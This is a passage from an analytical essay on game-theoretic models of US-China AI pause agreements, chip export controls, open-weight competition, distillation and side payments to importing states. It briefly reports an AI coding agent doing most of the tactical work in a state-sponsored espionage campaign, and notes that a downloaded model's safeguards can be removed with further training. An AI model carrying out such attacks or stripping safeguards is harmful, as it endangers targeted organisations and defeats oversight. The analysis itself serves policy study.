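In the game, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2, and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, both race and get 1.0. A 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, because a country that cheats can then expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for keeping the agreement.

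A shorter response window requires more monitoring to reach that 32 per cent. With a 12-month window, inspectors need to work fast enough to find a violation every 31 months on average. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, was still six months behind and got no help from diffusion, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Inspectors would then have to find a violation every 11 or 12 months, which takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

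| Follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion | Months to catch a paused leader | Monitoring needed at the start (main case = 1) | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (main case) | 12.0 | 1 | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 1.3 | Month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 1.6 | Month 2.5 |
| None, with computing power equal to the leader's | 4.4 | 2.7 | No agreement |

Both countries gain 1.5 from a pause, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. Monitoring costs more as the response window shrinks, and at the cost Gan assumes, it exceeds 1.5 once the window falls below 6.9 months. The window shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps doubling every six months while the models stay the same. A follower that starts cheating after two years catches up in 5.7 months instead of 12. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8 of a planned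 36, and even the two countries with equal computing power could start an agreement.

The 12 months in the main case are an assumption. Gan took that figure and the six-month lag from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusted the rate of diffusion to fit. The payoffs are illustrative. Gan assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and that the leader's chance to cheat doesn't grow with its computing power. If that chance did grow, the agreement might end at month 12.4. The game also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in Gan's scenario a leader that waited out the whole pause would still finish first.

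In the main case, the follower also has very little computing power of its own, and its research goes only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow. China's share of recently added capacity is about a seventh of the American share. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so a seventh of the leader's computing power would allow about 37 per cent of its speed. That falls between the second and third rows of the table, where an agreement lasts between two and a half and eight months. The comparison is rough because national totals include chips that serve customers.

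### One leader or two rivals

American firms earn most of the profits from AI, but American and Chinese organisations both release many of the leading models, so the two countries can race to develop AI.

If one country had both the money and the leading models, it could slow its developers down without negotiating with anyone, if it wanted to. With two rivals, how the gains from AI are divided affects whether the weaker one keeps an agreement. In Gan's main case, each country expects half of the strategic control over AI if both race. If the leader expected 55 per cent, the agreement could last only until month 10.8, and at 60 per cent only until month 2.9. The follower would gain less from a pause that preserved its smaller share, so it would be more tempted to cheat.

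In Gan's model, the prize is strategic control, and a more unequal prize shortens the agreement. A very unequal division of profits could do the same if governments cared enough about the money. A lead in capability lengthens the response window, but the model does not link the size of the lead to the division of the prize, so it cannot show which effect would be stronger if a larger lead also brought a larger share.

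A dominant country might also use its position to avoid limits. Blomquist and colleagues point out that great powers could set standards that mainly serve their own interests and protect their technological lead. The United States has already threatened 100 per cent tariffs to shield its technology firms from foreign digital taxes, and it could respond to foreign safety rules the same way.

In the model by Stone and colleagues, the only way members can punish a leader that breaks the rules is to stop cooperating. That threat is weak if the leader gains little from their cooperation. Importing states could refuse to buy American AI, but they would lose a useful service. The Netherlands and Taiwan could do more damage by withholding chipmaking machines or chips, but both rely on the United States for military protection.

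## The view that security outweighs profit

Countries that need American protection are unlikely to fall out with Washington over AI income. Supporters of this view think that the leading states also put security first, and that dividing the profits differently would change little. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that in a world without a common government "security is the highest end", and that states can safely pursue profit only once their survival is assured.

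Government budgets fit the view that security outweighs profit. The United States spends around $900 billion a year on defence, more than thirty times the corporate tax on Nvidia's profits. If China feared that better American AI could break into its military networks or find its submarines, a share of Nvidia's profits would hardly reassure it.

If this view is right, we would expect governments to give up AI income when they think it endangers them, and talks between the leading states to stall over military advantage more than over money.

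### Gains compared with a rival

Political scientists argued about a related question in the 1980s and 1990s. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), rejected the idea that governments accept any deal that leaves them better off. They also ask who gains more, he argued, because a partner may later become an enemy. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as

U = V − k × (W − V)

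Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state cares about the gap between them. k is high between enemies and low between allies.

Suppose selling chips to China would earn the United States 30, and the chips would be worth 50 to China beyond what it paid. If k is 1, the deal is worth 30 − 1 × (50 − 30) = 10 to the United States, which sells. If k is 2, the deal is worth 30 − 2 × (50 − 30) = −10, and the United States refuses it despite losing 30 in profit. The formula may explain why Washington tolerates the large profits of TSMC and SK Hynix, since k is lower for friendly places like Taiwan and South Korea. But nobody can measure k in advance, so it is easy to explain a refusal afterwards by saying k must have been high.

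In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal worked out when such comparisons prevent cooperation. The assurance game shows the effect between two rivals. In the second row, each state subtracts half of its rival's result from its own.

| | Both restrain | It races, rival restrains | It restrains, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only its own gains | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
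| Subtracts half of its rival's | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once each state subtracts more than a third of its rival's payoff from its own, because racing alone then beats mutual restraint.

Snidal found that concern about relative gains quickly becomes less of an obstacle to cooperation as the number of states grows. Suppose a deal gives state A 4 units and state B 6. If they are the only states, A falls behind its one rival. If there are eight others that gain nothing, A falls behind B but moves ahead of the other eight. If A refuses, B can make the same deal with C, which leaves A behind both. Snidal concluded that relative gains matter mainly when states are few or very unequal. Concern about them should therefore hinder a bargain between the United States and China the most, and an agreement with the many states that import AI much less.

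Robert Powell offered a different explanation in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991). In his model, states care only about their own well-being, but a state that gains more from a deal may use its advantage to attack. Suppose states A and B each hold land worth 5, and a deal raises B's chance of winning a war for all of it from 50 to 70 per cent. War would then bring B 7 on average, minus its losses from fighting. If those losses are 3, B keeps the peace and A can safely accept the deal. If they are 1, B attacks, so A should refuse.

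Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China extremely destructive, which should make relative gains less important. But cyberattacks are much cheaper than war. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Britain's cybersecurity agency estimated that one AI-run attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about £65.

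### When racing is too dangerous to be worth it

Putting security first does not always mean racing, because losing control of an AI system would threaten security too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which harms both states equally. A state that pauses may still win, with no risk of losing control of its own AI.

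The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction was around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction.

In the model, the states' choices depend on the capability gap between them, the advantage of winning over losing, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and the harm from losing control. That harm is measured relative to the value of a safe win, which is set to 1. Depending on these quantities, both states race ("preemption"), both pause ("safe harmony"), the leader pauses while the follower races ("subversion"), or each state does whatever it expects the other to do ("trust"), as in the assurance game.

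The table applies the paper's formulas to four pairs of rivals and shows how bad a loss of control has to be for each situation.

| Rivals | Both race | Trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, loser gets nothing | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
| Level, loser gets 30% of what the winner gets | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | – | Above 5.9 |
| Level, loser gets nothing, uncertainty doubled | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | – | Above 2.2 |
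| Leader has an 88% chance if both do the same, loser gets nothing | Below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The harm from losing control matters most, because a pause is possible in every row if that harm is large enough. If the loser of the race gets nothing, a government that considers losing control no worse than losing the race would set the harm at 0 and always race. A smaller advantage for the winner also helps, because a mutual pause then becomes stable at a lower level of harm.

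The model combines profit and military power in the winner's advantage, but its formulas can be adapted to separate them. Suppose a tenth of the advantage is profit, which the two states agree to share equally whoever wins. For evenly matched rivals, the cost needed for a stable mutual pause then falls only from 1.6 to 1.4. If half of the advantage is profit, it falls to about 0.5. So how profits are split makes little difference only if governments care mostly about military power.

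Governments act on the harm they perceive from AI, and Roussel and colleagues think this perceived harm is rising. They cite open letters, polls, the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, though, and it includes an American executive order on AI safety that Trump revoked in January 2025. The model also makes pausing look like a small sacrifice, because the states play only once and a pause removes all the danger without putting the prize out of reach.

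### Selling chips to China

Chip exports are the best available test of whether governments give up AI income for security. The United States has blocked sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia twice designed weaker chips to stay within the limits, and each time the government tightened the rules.

In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the second of these chips, the H20. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for unsold stock. It also lost $2.5 billion of sales that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion in the next. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. At Nvidia's usual margin, that would bring about $30 billion of operating profit and $6 billion of American corporate tax. The government was therefore giving up far less than the company, and the tax is less than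 1 per cent of the defence budget.

Even Nvidia's loss was smaller than it looks. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip that TSMC makes for it, any chip it can't sell in Shanghai can be sold in Texas instead. Its total sales kept growing in the year to January 2026, even though it sold very little in China. The controls would be a harder test of the view that security outweighs profit if chips were plentiful and Nvidia had no other buyers.

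The US government then allowed chip sales to China again, for a fee. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from China in return for export licences. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, if the government received 25 per cent. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as a tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, pass through the United States.

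A US rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences to export advanced chips. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must certify that there is enough supply for American customers, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States and check who will use them. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also reports a 50 per cent cap on volume.

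If the United States feared that H200s would strengthen China's army, collecting a 25 per cent fee would not make the chips less dangerous. In the earlier example, the sale earned the United States 30 and China 50. If Nvidia pays the fee out of its profit, both totals stay the same because the money stays in the United States. If Nvidia raises its price so that Chinese buyers pay the whole fee of 12.5, the United States gains 42.5 and China 37.5, and even a government with a very high k would sell.

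In deciding whether to sell chips to China, the American government weighed one security interest against another as well as against profit. Some American officials argued that Chinese companies would stay dependent on American chips if they could buy them. When Washington allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers and weapons makers need.

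China is also forgoing better chips to become less dependent on the United States. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry, AsiaOne reported.

The most advanced chips remain off limits to China at any price. Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip that China could buy with a licence. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the most advanced chips "simply not for sale", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). American policy therefore allows profit to influence sales of second-tier chips but not of the best ones.

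### Renting instead of buying

In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips covered the overseas subsidiaries of companies based in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, according to the legal note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But Chinese companies could still rent chips that they were not allowed to buy, for example by paying a data centre in Malaysia to use its chips.

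The rule issued on 16 November 2026 targeted this practice. It sets a threshold of 12 million units of processing performance for certain access to data centres, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). That equals about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, on the grounds that there is a high risk the chips will end up in China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). These countries stand to lose rental income for the sake of American security.

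The government has put security ahead of income from AI models too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The order reportedly followed evidence that Anthropic's most advanced model could find critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser on its own.

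### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have held several rounds of talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start new talks, and the first session took place that September as part of the trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

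Bessent expected the two sides to use their next session, in November, to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

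At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The Chinese account of the summit included a promise of more cooperation on AI (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). The only limit the summit set on AI was the promise to keep humans involved in major military operations.

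Trump and Xi have made more progress on trade. Their earlier meetings produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and a trade truce that lasts until 10 January 2027. The consultant George Chen, quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks it is easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI or chip controls. The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

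Security was the main sticking point in the talks, at least for Washington. Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The published accounts of the talks do not mention how AI profits are divided. China's complaint is partly economic. Its foreign ministry says the chip controls suppress China's high-tech industries, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States was due to expire a few days after that threat.

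Security can also be a reason to cooperate. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues think research on verifying AI agreements may suit rivals for a similar reason. They also describe an obstacle, the fear that joint work might improve the rival's AI more than one's own. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials supported the new talks with China on security grounds, saying the talks would show Washington Beijing's progress and vulnerabilities.

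### Profits that pay for military power

Critics of the view reply that profit and security are hard to separate, because AI profits pay for the technology that armies use. Nvidia might earn $30 billion of operating profit in China, which is more than it spends in a year on research and overheads. Some of that money would go into better chips, which the American military could also use. Huang often argued that export controls weakened the United States by cutting off this income and encouraging Chinese competitors.

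The same chips would also help Chinese developers, and perhaps the Chinese army. A ban helps American security if it slows China's AI more than the lost income slows America's. That depends on how long China needs to make equivalent chips. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. If he is wrong, the United States will have given up the income and gained little time.

A government can therefore care only about security and still want its companies to earn as much as possible from AI. It would resist sharing those profits with a rival, because the rival could spend its share on weapons or computing power. In Grieco's terms, paying a rival 10 lowers V by 10 and raises W by 10, so W − V rises by 20. If k is 2, the government counts the payment as a loss of 50. If it paid the same 10 to a country it did not see as a threat, k would be close to 0 and the loss would be only about 10.

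## Whether the leaders' rents will last

How much a government gains by guarding its companies' AI profits depends on how long those profits last. If rivals soon compete them away, the leading states have less to gain from racing, and there is less income for other countries to demand a share of. Those countries also have less need for a share, because competition has already made AI cheap for them.

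In the race for 400, a state did better by going fast only if winning was worth over 200 more than losing. Suppose the winner earns 100 a year until its rivals catch up. A four-year lead is worth 400, so both states race. If rivals catch up after eighteen months, the lead is worth only 150, and both states do better by holding back.

But a short lead can also give a developer a reason to rush. A developer that expects to stay ahead for three years can spend six months on extra testing and still collect two and a half years of profit. If it expects a rival to overtake it in four months, the same testing would use up the whole lead. This is true when rivals improve through their own research. When they catch up by copying a released model, they can't start until it is released, so testing delays the profit without reducing it.

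Easy switching between models and new rivals both lower developers' profits, but they have opposite effects on safety. In Gan's model of three competing developers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent if a head start counts for half as much, for example because customers can easily switch to a later model. If a fourth developer enters, the chance rises to 81 per cent, because each developer races harder.

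### Three months behind, at a third of the price

The price of the nearest substitute limits what a developer can charge, and the cheapest substitutes are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days downloadable models took to match the scores of closed models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. It also estimates that Chinese models, including closed ones, have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

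These figures measure how long ago the leaders had the ability that followers have now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that estimating how long a follower will need to reach today's best model requires a separate forecast. If the leaders have just made three months of unusually fast progress, a slower follower may need much longer than three months to repeat it.

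In October, 송태섭 (2026) reported in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task, 2.8 times less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but was slower and gave longer answers. At the time, it scored 55 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In early December, it trailed the best closed models on that index by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

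Smaller downloadable models are cheaper still. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests models on long chains of linked software requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 72.7 per cent, 3.6 points more than a downloadable model from DeepSeek, but cost about 22 times as much. The uncertainty ranges of all 19 models overlapped, so the difference may be due to chance.

Whether customers pay more for a slightly better model depends on what a failure costs them. Opus 5.5 costs about $3.80 more per task than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If each failed task takes $100 of an engineer's time to fix, four extra successes per hundred tasks save $4 a task, slightly more than the price difference. If a failure costs $10, Opus would need 38 extra successes per hundred tasks to cover the difference.

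Grogan argued in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (March 2026) that free models had already matched the best closed ones, so training large models no longer protected anyone's profits. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled over the next six months, which doesn't support this argument.

Grogan may be right but early. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They add that Fireworks, a company that runs downloadable models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's interface for software developers handled at the end of March.

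### Training on the leader's answers

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes it cheaper to catch up. For instance, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve an Alibaba model, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

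In September 2026 America's NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe that the companies took billions of tokens from these models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The advisory describes shared premium subscriptions and a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from.

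The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to its scale and to companies that break the American developers' terms of use. They write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models weren't released until August and September 2025.

American developers had made similar accusations before. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

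Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July, AsiaOne reported. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

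No one has directly measured the effect of distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that it lets a developer reach similar ability with several times less computing, which is probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of a leader's computing power. The evidence is patchy, and the savings differ widely between tests. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also describes the gains as uneven, though they can be very large where a developer has no training pipeline of its own for a skill.

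A rough calculation shows how much such savings could shorten a follower's lag. Suppose a follower has a tenth of a leader's computing power, both double their capacity every six months, and better methods cut the computing needed for any given ability tenfold every two years. Without distillation, the follower would be about 11 months behind. If distillation cut its computing needs to a third, the lag would be about six months, and at a fifth it would be about three. The measured lags fall in that range, but better engineering could also have produced them.

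Developers can try to stop distillation. The American agencies advise them to watch for suspicious accounts, share information with each other and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

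### What protects a lead

Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined. Developers use most of their computing power for experiments, so a developer with more of it can try more ideas. Copying helps a follower less than it seems, because a new training run can take three months and the leader also improves in that time.

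AI that helps with AI research could widen the gap further. A leader can run more copies of better models to speed up its own work, so it may pull ahead even if its advantage in computing stays the same. In April, Epoch AI thought this effect was small but likely to grow within a few years. A leader can also keep its strongest model for internal use, so that it gets the research benefit and rivals can't distil the model.

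### Customers who have learned one model

Customers may stay with a developer even after a rival offers something as good. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse this in a two-period economic model. In the first period, a developer sells a deployer access to its AI model. It chooses a high or low fee and how open to be, meaning how much information and how many tools it publishes. In the second, a rival offers an equally capable AI model at the low fee.

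Openness makes it cheaper for the deployer to adapt the developer's model, but also to adapt the rival's model later. The deployer's experience with the first model reduces only the cost of staying with the developer. The deployer therefore stays if its use of the first model, multiplied by the strength of learning k, is at least as large as the openness. The table shows the developer's best choice for one set of numbers used in the paper, with fees of 2.5 or 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5.

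| Strength of learning (k) | Best strategy | First fee | Openness | Deployer in second period | Fee income, first period | Fee income, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | "Harvest" | 2.5 | 1.5 | Leaves | 7.8 | 0 |
| 0.20 | "Defend" | 2.5 | 0.33 | Stays | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.25 | "Dominate" | 0.5 | 1.29 | Stays | 2.6 | 6.4 |

When learning is weak, the developer charges as much as it can and accepts losing the customer. When learning is stronger, it publishes less so that switching stays expensive. When learning is strongest, it gives up income at first to build up the customer's experience. But even a loyal customer pays only 0.5 in the second period, because the developer has to match its rival. Switching costs therefore protect the developer's sales more than its margin.

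A law requiring full openness could backfire. In the last row, the developer can no longer keep the customer, so it raises its first fee to 2.5, and the deployer uses the model less at first despite the greater openness. With these numbers, the later gain from the cheaper rival outweighs that loss, but Xu and colleagues find cases where it doesn't, which they call an "openness trap". The trap can disappear if deployers can take their experience to another model.

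### Suppliers that shut out rivals

A developer that also sells its own applications has another way to protect its profits. It can give competing applications slower service or fewer features, or steer users of its assistant away from them. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when worse service pays:

α × m × S × ((1 − S) + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is the profit the supplier's own application gains from the difference in quality, where α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model service, m is the supplier's margin on its application, S is that application's market share and s is each rival's share. The right side is the access income the supplier loses, where p is the access price, ρ is the chance that a rival takes part, η is how strongly that chance responds to service quality, and q is the quality the rival gets.

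If α and S are 0.5, m is 2 and s is 0.1, the left side is 0.3. If p is 0.4, ρ and q are 0.9 and η is 0.5, the right side is 0.2, so the supplier gains by giving rivals worse service. If η doubles because rivals can easily move to a downloadable model, the right side rises to 0.4, and equal treatment is more profitable. Besanson's model has only one supplier, so it probably overstates the danger in markets where customers can choose between several.

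Besanson thinks developers can earn longer-lasting rents by restricting access to their best models, because competition between ordinary models does not reduce those rents. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public but limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Such limits can also keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a developer is protecting the public or its profits.

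### What full publication would do

Gan's three developers would stop racing if they all published their findings about making AI more capable as soon as they had them. Everyone would work from the same frontier, so extra research by one developer would advance the others equally and not improve its own chance of winning the prize. Each would also bear the full danger of its own research in proportion to its benefit, because that research would advance the whole industry. In the main case, they would slow to the pace of a common rule, which carries a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

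Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of this. First, developers publish late, which gives them a head start. In the model's main case, a four-month lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.35. Second, developers keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Third, foreign rivals can read what developers publish, which the model leaves out.

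Downloadable models are also limited because their weights let people use them without revealing everything about how the developer trained them. The leaders keep their best models closed, so today's releases mostly let followers catch up and don't remove the leaders' reason to stay ahead.

Publishing a model's weights also creates a safety risk. A developer that sells access can block a customer who uses its model for cyberattacks, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards with some further training. If the 93-day lag also held for hacking skills, software makers would have about three months after the release of a dangerous closed model to fix the weaknesses it could find. After that, anyone could download a model about as good.

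An agreement between Washington and Beijing would also be harder to enforce, since developers elsewhere could build on the published models while the two countries held back. Publishing only safety findings would avoid much of this problem, but the competition for AI profits would continue.

### Who profits if models become cheap

Cheap models would still need chips, electricity and data centres. Suppose the German insurer that paid $100 for Claude switches to a downloaded model that costs 2.8 times less, or about $36. Suppose also that the whole $36 goes to a data-centre owner with the same margin and division of costs as before.

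| | Claude, American cloud | Downloaded model, American cloud | Downloaded model, German data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays | $100 | $36 | $36 |
| Developer's profit | −$3 | 0 | 0 |
| Data-centre owner's profit | $17 | $11 | $11 |
| Nvidia's profit | $12 | $7 | $7 |
| Memory, chip and equipment makers' profit | $2.60 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| American share of the profit | 91% | 92% | 38% |

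The insurer gains most, since it saves $64. The division of profit depends more on who owns the data centre than on who trained the model. Under these assumptions, the United States keeps nine tenths of a smaller total if an American cloud firm owns the data centre, but less than two fifths if a German one does. The owner's margin would probably fall, though, because any host can download and offer the same model.

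If the insurer then used 1.6 times as much computing, the cloud and chip firms would earn as much as before. Cheap models would therefore hurt Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix only if usage grew too slowly to make up for the lower price. ASML is safer still because it has a monopoly.

Importing countries would pay lower prices and have more control. Grogan argues that a government that holds a model's weights does not depend on the seller's policies or finances. That argument gained some support in June, when an American order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. China would gain too, even if its developers earned little from free models. AsiaOne reported that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers. Each customer who switches to a free Chinese model also takes income away from an American developer.

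American model developers and their shareholders would lose the most, and their suppliers could lose too. If falling prices left Anthropic unable to pay for the computing it has committed to buy, the cloud firms that built data centres for it would have to find other customers, and Nvidia could lose orders for new chips.

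## Whether sharing the profits can buy safety commitments

Cheap AI would benefit importing countries without giving them a reason to inspect data centres or turn away developers trying to escape limits. In the joining example, the importer stayed out because enforcing the rules cost it 3 and brought it only 2, although its membership was worth 10 to the leading state. If the leader pays the importer any amount between 1 and 10 to join, both are better off. If it pays 5, the importer gains 4 and the leader gains 5.

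A developer that wants a site outside the rules can narrow that range by making its own offer. If it offers 5, the leader has to pay at least 6, and if it offers more than 9, the leader cannot outbid it without losing money.

Enforcement alone would cost little compared with AI profits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, has a regular budget of roughly €430 million a year, less than half a per cent of Nvidia's operating profit.

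### Why very unequal stakes help

Payments do not hold a larger agreement together when the countries are alike. Barrett's pollution agreement stopped at three members, who got 4,600 each, because a fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. Suppose each of the three pays the fourth 200 to join, which brings its total to 6,200. The three payers now get 5,400 each, which is more than before. But each of them would get 6,200 by leaving while the other three carried on, so each has a reason to leave.

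In *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001), Barrett concluded that payments barely increase participation among identical countries but can increase it a lot when countries are very unequal. Countries with little at stake will do nothing unless someone pays them, so a country with a lot at stake cannot rely on them to act in its place.

*The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) tests whether payments can hold a group together by comparing the members' total payoff with the sum of what each would get if it alone left. If the members' total is at least as large, they can give each member what it would get outside, plus a share of any surplus. The table applies this test to the pollution example and to two AI agreements in which each importer's membership again lowers the risk by 1 point and costs the importer 3.

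| Group | Members' total | Sum of what each would get by leaving | Can payments hold the group together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four identical countries cutting pollution | 22,400 | 24,800 | No |
| A leader with 1,000 at stake, ten importers with 200 each | 270 | 280 | No |
| A leader with 1,000 at stake, ten importers with 20 each | 90 | 18 | Yes |

Ten importers with 200 each together gain 20 from every membership, so they have reason to continue without the leader. This tempts the leader to leave and benefit from the safety without paying. Importers with 20 each together gain only 2 from a membership that costs 3, so they would stop if the leader left. The leader therefore stays and pays each of them slightly more than 2.8, about 28 in all, for a gain of 100.

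The test is strict because it assumes that the others keep cooperating after a member leaves. If the importers with 200 each stopped cooperating once the leader left, payments could keep that group together too.

Finus and McGinty find that with well-designed payments, even an agreement of all countries can be stable and bring large gains, especially when benefits and costs are very unequal across countries. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, conclude more narrowly that inequality matters in their model only if countries can pay each other and differ in the damage they suffer, rather than in the cost of preventing it. Concentrated AI profits create a difference in damage, because the leader has more to lose from an accident. Those profits may keep importers out of an agreement, but they also give the leader a reason to pay importers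 to join.

### Withholding, checking and believing

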